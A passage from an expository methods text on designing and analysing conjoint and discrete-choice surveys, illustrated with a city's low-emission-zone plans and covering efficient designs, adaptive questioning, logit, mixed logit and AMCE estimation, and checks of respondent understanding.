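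Many of the city's 66 pairs would be wasted. If everyone prefers more avoided admissions, a lower cost and an exemption, then in 42 of the pairs one plan *dominates* the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Choosing the dominant plan reveals nothing about trade-offs, so only the other 24 pairs are useful. Dominance also depends on what people want. If some residents regard the exemption as a loophole, one plan dominates for everyone in only 24 of the 42 pairs. In those pairs, both plans include the exemption or both omit it, and one plan is at least as good on both admissions and cost and better on at least one of them.

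*Experimental design issues in choice-based conjoint applied to patient choice in healthcare* gives a simple way to avoid dominated profiles. Suppose a cancer drug has four possible side effects, each either mild or severe. If every profile in a set has exactly two severe side effects, none can dominate another, so patients have to decide which side effects they would rather live with. Some researchers include one dominated option to check that respondents are paying attention.

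#### Orthogonal plans

An *orthogonal main-effects plan* is a fraction in which the levels of any two attributes are uncorrelated, so that the separate effect of each attribute can be estimated. Take only the costs of €20 and €100, which leaves eight plans. These four are enough:

| Plan | Admissions avoided | Exemption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | no | €20 |
| 2 | 100 | yes | €100 |
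| 3 | 300 | no | €100 |
| 4 | 300 | yes | €20 |

Every level appears twice, and each combination of levels for any two attributes appears once. The effect of cost is the average value of plans 1 and 4 minus the average value of plans 2 and 3, since each pair of plans includes both levels of admissions and both levels of the exemption.

Using so few plans works only if there are no *interactions*, in which the value of one attribute depends on the level of another. Suppose residents think that an exemption matters more when the zone is strict, and give an extra 0.4 to any plan that combines it with 300 avoided admissions. In the table, only plan 4 does so. The extra 0.4 raises the average for the two cheap plans by 0.2, so the planners would estimate that saving €80 is worth 1.8, when it is really worth 1.6. The data from these four plans could not reveal the mistake. Researchers who expect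 an interaction therefore need a larger fraction that lets them separate it from the main effects.

Orthogonality does not prevent dominance either. Plan 4 is the best possible plan and dominates the other three, so three of the six possible pairs are useless.

#### Efficient designs and D-error

A design needs at least as many tasks as the model has coefficients, because each choice between two plans supplies one comparison. The city needs at least four tasks if it estimates separate part-worths for the cost levels (one coefficient each for admissions and the exemption, and two for cost). Bliemer and Rose report that researchers often use two or three times the minimum. Researchers can divide a long list of tasks into blocks and give each respondent one block, as Nicolet and colleagues did with 42 tasks in seven blocks of six.

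*Efficient designs* choose the tasks that should give the most precise estimates. The usual criterion is the D-error:

D-error = det(Ω)^(1/K)

Here Ω is the covariance matrix of the estimates, which has their variances on the diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. The determinant, det, condenses the uncertainty about all K coefficients into one number, and the power 1/K adjusts for the number of coefficients. If two uncorrelated estimates have variances of 0.04 and 0.01, the determinant is 0.0004 and the D-error is 0.02. Doubling the number of respondents halves the D-error. It depends on the units and the model, so it is useful for comparing designs for the same survey but not different surveys.

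The covariance matrix is the inverse of the information that the tasks supply. In a logit model, a choice between two options gives this much information about one coefficient, considered by itself:

p(1 − p)d²

Here d is the difference between the options on that attribute, and p is the probability that a respondent picks the first option. Information therefore grows as the options differ more on the attribute, but shrinks when nearly everybody makes the same choice. Calculating p requires the coefficients that the survey is supposed to measure, so the planners use guesses for these, called *priors*.

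Suppose the planners want to learn the weight of a euro by offering two plans that avoid the same number of admissions. One includes the exemption, worth 0.6, and costs either €40 or €80 more than the other:

| True weight of a euro | Extra cost of the exemption | Share choosing the exemption | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | €40 | 45% | 396 |
| 0.02 | €80 | 27% | 1,258 |
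| 0.05 | €40 | 20% | 254 |
| 0.05 | €80 | 3% | 200 |

If the weight on each euro is 0.02, the €80 task is about three times as informative as the €40 task. If the weight is 0.05, hardly anyone would pay €80 for the exemption, so the €40 task is more informative. A designer who knows nothing about the weights could set every prior to zero, which assumes that respondents are equally likely to choose either option and favours the widest differences between options.

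Priors can come from earlier studies or experts, but a pilot is the most direct source. *Social Preferences for Orphan Drugs* describes a survey on which drugs for rare diseases France should reimburse. The researchers designed the pilot with zero priors and used its results to design the main study. *An information ecology approach to preferences for online medical consultation platforms* used an orthogonal design because reliable priors were lacking, on the grounds that bad guesses can make an efficient design less robust.

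Even with good priors, a computer usually cannot find the best design. Bliemer and Rose calculate that there are about 147 quadrillion ways to choose six tasks for a survey about laptops, with just three attributes of three levels each. Software instead searches for a design with a low D-error, and can exclude dominated pairs and impossible combinations.

Kinter and colleagues compared orthogonal and D-efficient designs in a randomised trial. They randomly assigned outpatients with schizophrenia in Germany to one of the two designs and asked them to choose between pairs of patient profiles that differed in seven attributes. The two sets of coefficients did not differ significantly (p = 0.69). The D-efficient design gave smaller standard errors for six of the seven coefficients, but only two of these differences were significant. Its model predicted choices slightly less well, but not significantly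 so. Kinter and colleagues call the results statistically equivalent. This claim is stronger than the evidence allows, because a larger sample might have found a difference, as they acknowledge. Still, the trial gives no reason to expect that switching between these designs would change a study's main conclusions.

Researchers still use both efficient and orthogonal designs. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* reports that, among 25 recent choice experiments on medical uses of AI whose methods are known, 13 used D-efficient or D-optimal designs and seven used orthogonal or fractional ones. *Constructing experimental designs for discrete-choice experiments* (2013), a task force report, compares the available approaches without endorsing any. In a survey of the general public, extra respondents can make up for a less efficient design. Efficiency matters more when few people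 can be surveyed, such as patients with a rare disease.

### Randomised profiles and odd combinations

Researchers assign the levels in a conjoint experiment at random, so they need neither prior estimates of preferences nor a fixed list of tasks. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* presents the design as an improvement on survey experiments that change one detail at a time, because respondents can judge several components together. Over many respondents, the random draws cover all combinations, so researchers can detect interactions that a small subset of combinations would hide.

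The disadvantage is that many draws are uninformative. If the computer drew two low-emission plans independently, in two-thirds of tasks they would be identical or one would dominate the other. The problem shrinks with more attributes. With eight attributes of two levels each, it affects about a fifth of tasks, even if everyone agrees on which level of each attribute is better.

Random draws also produce implausible profiles. If the city's survey listed the vehicles that must pay, the computer might combine "lorries only" with 300 avoided admissions, which could be physically impossible. If researchers exclude that combination, plans with 300 avoided admissions will charge cars more often than other plans, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of avoided admissions with the effect of charging cars. As *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* explains, researchers can still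 recover the average marginal component effect, but they need to use a regression that accounts for the restriction and then take a weighted average of its results.

Researchers have also worried that odd profiles confuse respondents or make them take the survey less seriously. Bansak and Jenke (2025), in *Odd Profiles in Conjoint Experimental Designs*, tested this with an eye-tracker that recorded respondents' gaze 60 times a second. Each of their 147 respondents made 60 choices between political candidates and 60 between immigrants, with eight attributes per profile. Some blocks of tasks contained no odd combinations, while others included unusual ones (such as a female construction worker), nonsensical ones (such as a medical doctor without a graduate degree), or both.

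Odd combinations barely changed how much of a profile people looked at. Bansak and Jenke found only a few significant effects in 36 tests of whether attention changed with the number of odd combinations, and those effects did not recur across the two topics. A one-standard-deviation increase in that number always changed attention by less than 0.04 standard deviations. Choices did not change substantially or consistently either. Most of the respondents were students and 79% leaned Democratic, so a more varied public could react differently. But the test was demanding, because more than 70% of profiles in the blocks with both kinds of oddity contained at least one.

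Bansak and Jenke conclude that researchers should decide whether to exclude odd profiles on statistical and substantive grounds. In a policy survey, there are often good substantive grounds for excluding them, because the average marginal component effect averages over all the profiles in the design, and a council has no use for reactions to plans it could never adopt. Bansak and Jenke also suggest that oddity matters so little because respondents judge the attributes one by one instead of judging the profile as a whole. If so, a conjoint experiment may miss interactions between attributes that would matter once people lived with a real policy.

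### What respondents may answer

In a *forced choice*, respondents must pick one of the profiles. Their choices show which plan they prefer, but not whether they want a low-emission zone at all. In the earlier logit example, plan B won 65% of forced choices against plan A. Suppose that having no zone has a utility of 1, compared with 0.6 for B and 0 for A. If respondents could also choose "no zone", the logit formula predicts that 49% would do so, while 33% would choose B and 18% would choose A. A council that saw only the forced choices could wrongly conclude that plan B was popular.

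Bliemer and Rose report that researchers generally recommend including a status quo option where one applies, and that forced and unforced choices can give very different results. A *dual-response* format collects both kinds of choice. Nicolet and colleagues first asked people to choose between two models of care, then repeated the question with "my current model" added as an option. Respondents chose their current model in 61% of tasks, and 65 of the 301 chose it every time.

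Such answers are hard to interpret because a person may like the current system, distrust the alternatives or want to avoid a difficult comparison. Bliemer and Rose cite one study that linked keeping the status quo to how complex the task was, and another that linked refusing to choose to how attractive the alternatives were. Wording can also affect how often people opt out. In one experiment on consumer goods, more people opted out when the option was to keep their current brand than when it was to buy nothing. The forced answers remain useful because respondents who always keep the status quo reveal nothing about how they value the attributes.

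Respondents can also put the options in order. A *ranking* of three plans contains two choices, the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two. In *best-worst scaling*, respondents mark only the best and the worst. With three plans this gives a full ranking, and with four it settles five of the six pairwise comparisons. In the technique's three common forms, respondents compare whole profiles, the levels within a single profile, or items in a list, such as policy goals. They choose between complete plans only in the first form, so the other two are further from the decision a council has to make.

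The additional answers improve precision only if respondents base them on the same preferences and take about the same care with each. People may look for one fatal flaw when they reject the worst plan but weigh all the attributes when they choose the best, or they may give less thought to the lower places in a ranking. Researchers can check for this by comparing part-worths estimated from the best choices with those estimated from the worst.

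### Letting each answer select the next question

With a fixed design, every respondent in a block gets the same tasks, including tasks whose answers are already predictable for that person. In *adaptive* surveys, software uses a respondent's earlier answers to choose the next question.

Olivier Toubia and colleagues developed the *polyhedral* method in the early 2000s. Suppose a resident would pay between €0 and €80 a year for 200 more avoided admissions, and an amount in the same range for the exemption. Each possible pair of amounts is a point in a square. If the resident accepts an extra €40 for the avoided admissions, the software removes the half of the square where those admissions are worth less than €40. It then looks for a question that cuts the remaining area roughly in half across its longest side. After ten exact halvings, about a thousandth of the square is left, and the centre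 of that remaining area serves as the estimate. With more attributes, the square becomes a many-sided solid, or polyhedron, which gives the method its name.

A mistaken answer can permanently bias the estimate. Suppose the resident would pay €25 for the admissions but clicks the wrong plan in the first task. The software discards every value below €40, so later truthful answers can push the estimate down towards €40 but never to €25. In a fixed design, the other answers would outweigh a single mistake. Later versions of the method give each answer some probability of being wrong, so values below €40 keep a small weight and the estimate can recover.

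In PAPRIKA ("potentially all pairwise rankings of all possible alternatives"), published by Paul Hansen and Franz Ombler in 2008, respondents rank two plans at a time. The plans differ in only two attributes, and respondents assume everything else is equal. After each answer, the software skips any comparisons whose answers logically follow from those already given. If necessary, it goes on to plans that differ in three or more attributes.

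Take a resident with the part-worths from the first low-emission example (1.2 for 200 more avoided admissions, 0.5 for the exemption and 0.4 for each €40 cut in cost). These seven answers determine the order of all 12 low-emission plans:

| Choice | Preferred |
|---|---|
| 200 more admissions avoided, or €80 off | admissions |
| Exemption, or €80 off | €80 off |
| Exemption, or a cut from €100 to €60 | exemption |
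| Exemption, or a cut from €60 to €20 | exemption |
| 200 more admissions avoided, or exemption and €80 off | exemption and €80 off |
| 200 more admissions avoided, or exemption and a cut from €100 to €60 | admissions |
| 200 more admissions avoided, or exemption and a cut from €60 to €20 | admissions |

The resident first ranks the admissions above an €80 saving, then ranks that saving above the exemption. The admissions must therefore rank above the exemption, so the resident never has to compare the two directly. In this way, seven answers settle all 24 pairs that involve a trade-off. The software then finds part-worths that reproduce the order, although, as with any ranking, many different sets may fit.

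The same logic can multiply mistakes. Suppose the first task offers the resident 200 more avoided admissions or a cut from €100 to €60, and the resident clicks the cut by accident. The resident then truthfully ranks the exemption above the same cut. The software now wrongly infers that the exemption is worth more than the admissions, and nine of the 24 pairs end up in the wrong order. Even if the resident answers everything else truthfully, no contradiction appears, because the software skips the questions that would have exposed the mistake. Repeating a few early questions at the end would catch some of these errors. The method also assumes that part-worths add up, so it cannot detect interactions in the comparisons it skips.

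Adaptive questions do not always shorten a survey. *Experimental design issues in choice-based conjoint applied to patient choice in healthcare* describes a version by Charles Cunningham and colleagues in which patients first build their own preferred set of levels. The options they then choose advance from round to round until one wins. This takes longer at the start, but Cunningham and colleagues argue that patients may prefer it because it is more engaging.

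### Knowing when to stop

Researchers can also adapt the number of respondents. They normally fix it in advance by calculating how many people they would need to detect an effect of a certain size, but a conjoint experiment measures many effects at once, and nobody knows beforehand how large each will be. Checking the results as they arrive and stopping once one is significant makes false positives more likely, because each check gives a random fluctuation another chance to pass the test. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* simulates surveys in which no attribute has any effect, with a check after every ten respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th. Conventional tests at the 5% level produced a false positive in about 35% of these surveys.

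The paper replaces these tests with the *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that resembles a gambler's bankroll. The gambler starts with €1 and bets against the claim that an attribute has no effect. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching €20 is at most one in 20. Researchers can therefore check the evidence after every respondent and reject the claim as soon as the measure reaches 20, while keeping the risk of a false positive to at most 5%. For conjoint data, this guarantee is approximate and improves as the sample grows. In the simulation, the false positive rate stayed below 5%.

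Researchers can stop when an effect becomes significant, when its estimate is precise enough, or when both are true. A council would usually want precision, because knowing only that the exemption has some effect does not help it much, and an estimate that has only just become significant may still be very imprecise.

For effects and sample sizes common in political science, stopping once the result was significant often ended the simulated surveys early at least half the time and saved more than a quarter of the planned sample on average. The savings are larger when the true effect is larger than the one researchers planned for, reaching 65–80% of the sample when it is two to three times as large.

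The paper also reanalyses a survey of 18,021 Europeans who chose between asylum seekers. The effect of the reason for migrating would have been clear after about 400 respondents, and the effect of coming from Syria after about 5,800. Anytime-valid intervals, which let researchers stop collecting data at any time, are wider than conventional ones. At the full sample size, they excluded zero for 20 of the 27 effects, compared with 24 for conventional intervals.

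The guarantee also depends on respondents being independent draws from the same population. If keen drivers answer a city's survey on the first day and other residents take a week, stopping early would give the council a precise estimate of those drivers' preferences rather than those of all residents.

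## Estimating preferences from the answers

Economists and marketing researchers usually fit a utility function to the answers, while political scientists more often estimate causal effects without one. Both approaches can use the same choice data, but they have developed so separately that *The Conjoint Cookbook*, a guide to both, describes them as two worlds that "know nothing about each other". The two approaches address different questions, and a council can easily mistake one type of result for the other.

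### Finding the most likely coefficients

To fit a logit model, an analyst looks for the coefficients that make the observed answers most probable. Suppose the city asks three questions and gets 100 answers to each. When two plans differ only in the exemption, 65 residents choose the plan that has it. When the plans differ only by €40 in yearly cost, 69 choose the cheaper one. When the plan with the exemption also costs €40 more, 50 choose it.

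Let e be the value of the exemption, c the value of saving €40, and G(x) the logit formula 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The *likelihood* is the product of the probabilities of all 300 answers. Analysts work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

65 ln G(e) + 35 ln G(−e) + 69 ln G(c) + 31 ln G(−c) + 50 ln G(e − c) + 50 ln G(c − e)

The first two questions taken alone would give e = 0.619 and c = 0.800. But then only about 45 residents should have chosen the exemption in the third question, not 50. No pair of values fits all three results exactly, so *maximum likelihood estimation* finds the best compromise:

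| e | c | Predicted choices in the three questions | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0, 50.0, 50.0 | −207.9 |
| 0.619 | 0.800 | 65.0, 69.0, 45.5 | −196.4 |
| 0.681 | 0.736 | 66.4, 67.6, 48.6 | −196.1 |

The last row gives the maximum log-likelihood. Software finds it by adjusting the coefficients until no small change raises it. A simple logit model like this one has only one peak, so that point is the overall maximum. There, the predicted totals match the observed ones. The model predicts 115 choices of plans with the exemption (66.4 + 48.6), and residents made 115 (65 + 50).

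The estimates are more precise when the log-likelihood falls steeply on either side of its peak, because the data then rule out most other values. Calculating standard errors from this steepness assumes that all the answers are independent, which is wrong when each resident answers twelve tasks, so analysts usually correct the standard errors by grouping the answers by resident.

### Near-duplicate plans

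In a logit model, the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference between their utilities, regardless of what other options are available. This is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA. Suppose half of residents would choose plan B and half would choose to have no zone. The council then adds plan B2, which differs from plan B only in the colour of the windscreen sticker. The odds between plan B and "no zone" must stay even, and B2 has the same utility as B, so the model predicts that a third of residents will choose each option. Predicted support for having a zone rises from 50% to 67%. In reality, supporters of the zone would split between the two versions, and about half of residents would still choose "no zone".

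The mistake comes from assuming the errors are independent. A resident may like plan B for reasons the researcher cannot observe, such as a child with asthma, and those reasons apply equally to B2. A more elaborate utility function does not fix this by itself. According to *Amortized Inference for Correlated Discrete Choice Models via Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026), many machine-learning models of choice make the systematic part of utility very flexible but keep independent Gumbel errors, so their predictions still obey IIA. A nested logit model relaxes the assumption by grouping the zone plans and letting their errors be correlated.

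A survey that offers only two plans at a time cannot show directly how a third plan would affect the choice between them. In *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*, Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026) tested for such effects by asking people to rank up to six profiles. They split each ranking into pairs (four profiles give six pairs) and analysed the pairs as separate forced choices. This is valid only if the other profiles did not affect how people ordered each pair. The violation rate stayed below 25% even with six profiles, and excluding the violators hardly changed the estimated effects. Compared with forced choices, standard errors shrank by 12–13% with one extra profile and by up to 55% with six profiles. They recommend four profiles for most surveys, as a compromise between precision and validity.

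Random assignment makes the other profiles vary independently of the pair, so their influence largely averages out. A forecast for a ballot with three particular versions of the zone lacks this averaging, so a violation rate anywhere near a quarter would matter.

### Letting residents differ

A plain logit model gives everyone the same coefficients. Suppose instead that half of residents favour a zone by 3 units of utility and the other half oppose it by 3. Plan B is then chosen over "no zone" by 95% of the first half and 5% of the second, so overall support is 50%. When the council adds the duplicate plan, support for a zone rises to 98% in the first half and 9% in the second, or 53% overall. This is much more sensible than the plain model's prediction of 67%. Each resident's choices still satisfy IIA, although the population's combined choices do not. Analysts commonly allow for such differences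 in three ways.

A *mixed logit* model assumes that each coefficient varies across the population according to a distribution, usually a normal one. The probability of a choice is the logit formula averaged over that distribution:

P(B) = ∫ P(B given β) f(β) dβ

Here β is a set of coefficients and f(β) is how common that set is among residents. Software approximates the integral by averaging over many random draws of β. The model estimates a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient. If the exemption's coefficient is normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, about 69% of residents want the exemption and 31% do not. These shares depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. A normally distributed cost coefficient with a mean of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02 implies that 16% of residents would rather pay more, so analysts often choose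 a distribution that allows only negative values.

*Latent class* models assume that respondents fall into a small number of groups and that everyone in a group has the same preferences. The analyst chooses the number of groups, usually by comparing how well different numbers fit the data. The model estimates the size of each group, its coefficients, and the probability that a given respondent belongs to it. For example, 60% of residents might belong to a group that chooses the exemption 80% of the time when all else is equal, and 40% to a group that does so 30% of the time. A resident who chooses it in three out of three such choices then has a 97% chance of belonging to the larger group (0.6 × 0.8³ against 0.4 × 0.3³). Because the groups are easy to explain, a council may forget that they are a simplification and that real residents may not fall into types.

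*Hierarchical Bayes* models also start from a distribution of preferences across the population, but they return an estimate for every respondent. Each estimate combines the respondent's own answers with the population average. Suppose the average value of the exemption is 0.5, with a variance of 0.25 between residents, and one resident's answers alone give an estimate of 2.0 with an error variance of 0.75. The resident's answers get a weight of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75), or a quarter, so the combined estimate is 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.5, or about 0.9. With four times as many answers, the weight would rise to 57% and the estimate to about 1.4. As *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) notes, this approach improves estimates for individuals when each person answers only a few questions.

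With very few answers per person, however, the estimates are mostly the population average. *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data* (Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu, 2026) simulated 14,818 respondents who each completed five tasks, with 28 coefficients to estimate per person. The estimated individual preferences had a correlation of 0.001 with the true ones for mixed logit and 0.044 for hierarchical Bayes. The comparison favours the paper's own method, which reached 0.476, because the simulation used that method to generate the "true" preferences, but five answers are still too few to estimate 28 coefficients.

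### Effects without a utility function

Now suppose the city runs a conjoint experiment in which a computer gives each plan the exemption with a probability of 50%. Residents choose 58% of the plans with the exemption and 42% of the plans without it. These percentages are *marginal means*, the average rates at which respondents choose profiles that contain a given level.

The *average marginal component effect* (AMCE) of the exemption is the difference between the two, 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) sets out this relationship formally. The AMCE is the change in a profile's chance of being chosen when one attribute moves from a reference level to another, averaged over respondents, the profile's other attributes, and the profiles it competes with.

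An AMCE of 16 percentage points understates the exemption's advantage in a direct contest. In half of the tasks, either both plans have the exemption or neither does, which pulls both marginal means towards 50%. In the other half, the plan with the exemption wins 66% of the time, so the exemption's marginal mean is 58% (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.58). None of these figures measures the share of residents who want the exemption, since someone who wants it may still reject a plan for its cost.

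Analysts can also estimate the AMCE with an ordinary linear regression of the choices on the attribute levels. Besides random assignment, they assume that earlier tasks do not affect later answers and that a plan's position on the left or right does not affect the choice. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* proves that the regression recovers the AMCE even when preferences are not additive.

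### The other plans in the survey

One drawback of averaging over the other attributes is that the AMCE depends on which combinations respondents saw. Suppose the exemption makes residents 24 percentage points more likely to choose a strict plan, which avoids 300 admissions, but only 8 points more likely to choose a lenient one, which avoids 100. With the same preferences and the same competing plans, the AMCE is 16 points if the survey shows strict and lenient plans equally often, 22.4 points if nine plans in ten are strict, and 9.6 points if only one in ten is strict.

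The effect can even change sign. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) reports such a change in a reanalysis of an American experiment on voters and women candidates. In the original study, 1,583 people each compared ten pairs of candidates who varied on 13 attributes. Every level of an attribute was equally likely, so two-thirds of the Republican candidates were neutral on abortion or supported abortion rights. Only 3 of the 296 Republicans in the real Congress of the time held either position.

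De la Cuesta and colleagues then averaged over profiles that resembled real members of Congress:

| Other attributes resemble | Effect of being a woman on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Every level equally likely | −1.25 points |
| Real Republican legislators | −2.20 points |
| Real Democratic legislators | +2.64 points |

De la Cuesta and colleagues simulated the last two figures from the original survey answers. They fitted a model with interactions between every pair of attributes and used it to estimate what more realistic profiles would have produced. The profile distribution made little difference to the results for presidential candidates, because gender hardly interacted with the other attributes. An attribute's AMCE changes only if the mix of profiles changes and the attribute interacts with something in that mix.

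Researchers can draw the profiles from a realistic distribution, which gives more precise estimates, or reweight the results with a model of the interactions. Few political scientists did either in the early years. Of the articles from 2014 to 2018 that de la Cuesta and colleagues reviewed, 88% used the same probability for every level.

### Comparing groups of residents

A council will also want to know whether drivers and non-drivers want different things. Comparing their AMCEs can mislead, because each AMCE is relative to a reference level about which the groups may already disagree. Take these marginal means for yearly cost:

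| | €20 | €60 | €100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Non-drivers | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Both groups choose €60 plans exactly half the time. With €20 as the reference level, the AMCE of €60 is −0.12 for drivers and −0.04 for non-drivers, so drivers seem more opposed to €60 plans. With €100 as the reference level, it is +0.12 for drivers and +0.04 for non-drivers, so drivers seem more favourable to the same plans. Changing the reference level, which is often chosen arbitrarily, reverses the finding.

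Hung and colleagues cite *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (2020), by Thomas Leeper, Sara Hobolt and James Tilley, among other works, on why marginal means may be the better measure. Marginal means do not need a reference level, so readers can see from the table where the groups agree. They also show whether respondents tend to accept a level or merely dislike it less than the reference.

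However, noise distorts marginal means just as it does logit coefficients, so the non-drivers in the table may care about cost as much as drivers do but answer more carelessly.

### Interactions hidden in the average

An AMCE of zero does not mean that an attribute has no effect. Suppose residents see the exemption as a necessary protection in a strict zone and as a needless loophole in a lenient one. The table shows how often they choose each kind of plan:

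| | No exemption | Exemption | Effect of the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient zone (100 admissions avoided) | 0.45 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| Strict zone (300 admissions avoided) | 0.55 | 0.65 | +0.10 |

The two effects cancel, so the AMCE of the exemption is zero. A council that adopted the strict zone and dropped the exemption to save administrative work would lose 10 points of support. An additive logit model would lead to the same mistake, because its coefficient for the exemption would also be zero. With either approach, the analyst can avoid this mistake by estimating the interaction.

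In *Adaptive Randomization in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Gosciak, Molitor and Lundberg (2026) write that human choices are often interactive as well as multi-dimensional, but interactions are hard to measure. In a table like this one, the interaction is the difference between two effects, each estimated from half the data. Its standard error is twice that of the AMCE, so detecting an interaction as large as a main effect takes about four times as many answers. There are also many possible interactions to test. The candidate experiment had 13 attributes and therefore 78 pairs that might interact, and testing them all at the 5% level would produce about four false positives even if no pair interacted. According to *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025), forced choices make the task harder because they often contain measurement error and carry less information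 than numerical ratings. A sensible approach is to decide before the survey which few interactions could change the policy, and design the survey to measure those.

### What each approach offers a council

| Question | Utility model | AMCE and marginal means |
|---|---|---|
| Does the exemption make plans like these more popular on average? | Yes, through the model's predictions | Yes, directly from the choices |
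| How much extra cost would cancel out the benefit of the exemption? | A ratio of two coefficients | No direct answer |
| How many residents would choose plan A over plan B? | A predicted share, even for plans that nobody saw | Only an observed share, if enough respondents saw that pair |
| How much do residents differ? | A distribution, groups or individual estimates, depending on the model | Averages for groups the analyst has defined |

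The AMCE is the safer answer to the first question because it relies mainly on random assignment. The other three matter more once the council has to choose a complete plan. The council can add up part-worths to predict a contest between two plans, but it cannot do this with AMCEs, because they are changes in probability and a probability cannot exceed 100%. The utility model can make the prediction, but if it omits an important interaction between attribute levels, the error carries over into every plan that combines those levels. Analysts can guard against this by keeping a few tasks out of the estimation and checking how well the model predicts the answers to them.

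### A structural estimator

Acharya and colleagues try to combine the two approaches. Their method uses a neural network to turn each respondent's characteristics, such as age, income and party, into a full set of coefficients for that person, which then go into an ordinary logit formula. The software trains the network by maximising the logit likelihood. Researchers do not have to assume that preferences follow a normal distribution or fall into a few groups.

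Transport researchers had already used neural networks in this way. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) describes TasteNet-MNL, a 2022 model that also predicts individual tastes from personal characteristics. Acharya and colleagues apply the idea to randomised conjoint experiments and add a way to get valid confidence intervals for the averages. They divide respondents into groups, usually ten, and predict each group's coefficients with a network trained on the other groups, so that no one's answers influence their own prediction. They then adjust the averages using the differences between predicted and actual choices. In their simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time contained it only 3% of the time without this adjustment, and always with it.

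Like any utility model, the method gives trade-offs and predictions for complete plans. If the model is correct, its average effect for each attribute also equals the AMCE. Acharya and colleagues use this as a check, and in their applications the two sets of estimates are nearly the same. But this is weak evidence for the model, because maximum likelihood makes a logit model's predicted totals match the observed ones, so a wrong model can also pass the check. In the example of the strict and lenient zones, an additive model would estimate no average effect of the exemption, exactly matching the AMCE, and neither estimate would show the interaction.

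Results for individuals need separate evidence, and the best comes from a survey in which 2,000 Americans chose between tax plans that set a rate for each of six income brackets. Some had also stated their ideal tax rates, which were withheld from the network. Among the 401 who gave an ideal rate for both the lowest and the highest bracket, the estimated preference for taxing the top more than the bottom correlated at 0.43 with the stated one. The network had learned something about individuals, but much of the variation between them remained unexplained.

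Another application shows how much such results can change with the respondent characteristics and settings used in the analysis. In an experiment on political candidates, 1,191 respondents each made three choices, and the average effect of a candidate's gender was close to zero. Acharya and colleagues reported in April 2026 that this average concealed a near-consensus, with 83% of respondents preferring women. *Example: Candidate Choice*, a later analysis in their user guide to sconjoint, the software for the method, used the same data but more respondent characteristics and different settings. It found that 54% preferred women, with Democrats on average preferring women and Republicans preferring men. The average effect for male candidates hardly changed, from −0.11 to −0.10.

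The guide's chapter on *Estimands* now gives minimum requirements for each kind of result:

| Result | Tasks per respondent | Variation in preferences explained by characteristics | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | any reasonable design | no minimum | no minimum |
| Share of people who favour a level | 5 | 35% | no minimum |
| Preferences of individuals | 8 | 55% | no minimum |
| Individual trade-offs, such as willingness to pay | 10 | 55% | 5,000 |

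The candidate experiment, with three tasks per person, is enough to estimate only the averages. The guide calls its test of these requirements experimental and warns against using it as a pass mark, partly because the test can overstate how much the characteristics explain. A city that gave twelve tasks to each of 400 residents would have enough tasks for every row, but far too few respondents for the last row. The city also could not know in advance whether income, age and car ownership explain even a third of the differences in what its residents want.

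## How people without expertise answer

An estimator produces coefficients from any set of answers, including those of residents who misread the questions or clicked at random. Few residents have studied air pollution or road charging, so the council needs to know whether they understood the plans and whether their choices reflect a ranking they would stand by.

### Checking that respondents understand

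In *Respondent Understanding in Discrete Choice Experiments*, Pearce, Harrison and colleagues (2021) reviewed 75 health studies that considered or assessed understanding. Some defined understanding as knowing the terms used for the attributes, others as grasping the idea of choosing between profiles. Very few considered whether respondents were engaged. Researchers mostly checked understanding through interviews before the survey, test questions within it, or respondents' own reports. They reported the results so inconsistently that it is hard to say what share of respondents typically fails.

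People often have trouble with probabilities. In a city of 600,000 people, avoiding 300 hospital admissions a year lowers the average resident's risk by about 1 in 2,000, or 0.05 percentage points. Residents may find 300 admissions impressive and 0.05 percentage points negligible, although both describe the same benefit. Researchers can check whether residents are using the numbers by varying the size of the reduction. If residents value a reduction of 3 in 2,000 no more than one of 1 in 2,000, they are probably reacting to the idea of lower risk and ignoring the number.

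Researchers commonly test respondents by offering a dominated plan, repeating an earlier task, or checking *transitivity*, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The table shows how often two imaginary residents would fail these tests, one who clicks at random and one who follows the logit model with the coefficients used earlier (0.004 per admission avoided, 0.6 for the exemption and −0.02 per euro).

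| Test | Random clicking | Logit model |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible plan against the worst | 50% | 5% |
| Same answer twice, for plans 0.6 units of utility apart | 50% | 46% |
| Transitivity, for three plans with utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1.4 | 25% | 18% |

Only the first test clearly separates the two residents. Someone who clicks at random passes the transitivity test three times out of four, because only two of the eight possible sets of answers form a cycle. Real respondents should repeat their choices more often than the logit figure suggests, since the model treats everything the researcher cannot observe as noise. A resident who chooses plan B because their child has asthma will probably choose it again ten minutes later. Repeating a task therefore helps researchers estimate how much of the unexplained variation is random.

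Dropping everyone who fails a check can bias the results. A respondent who takes a low insurance premium as a sign of poor care, as some may have done in the Swiss pilot, could choose a "dominated" option for a sensible reason. People with weak preferences are also more likely to contradict themselves when a task is repeated, so they are dropped more often. Suppose nobody is careless, but half of residents choose a plan with the exemption 95% of the time, while the other half barely care and choose it 50% of the time. If the city repeats a task about the exemption, about 10% of the first half and 50% of the second will contradict themselves. Dropping them raises average support in the other tasks from 72.5% to 79%.

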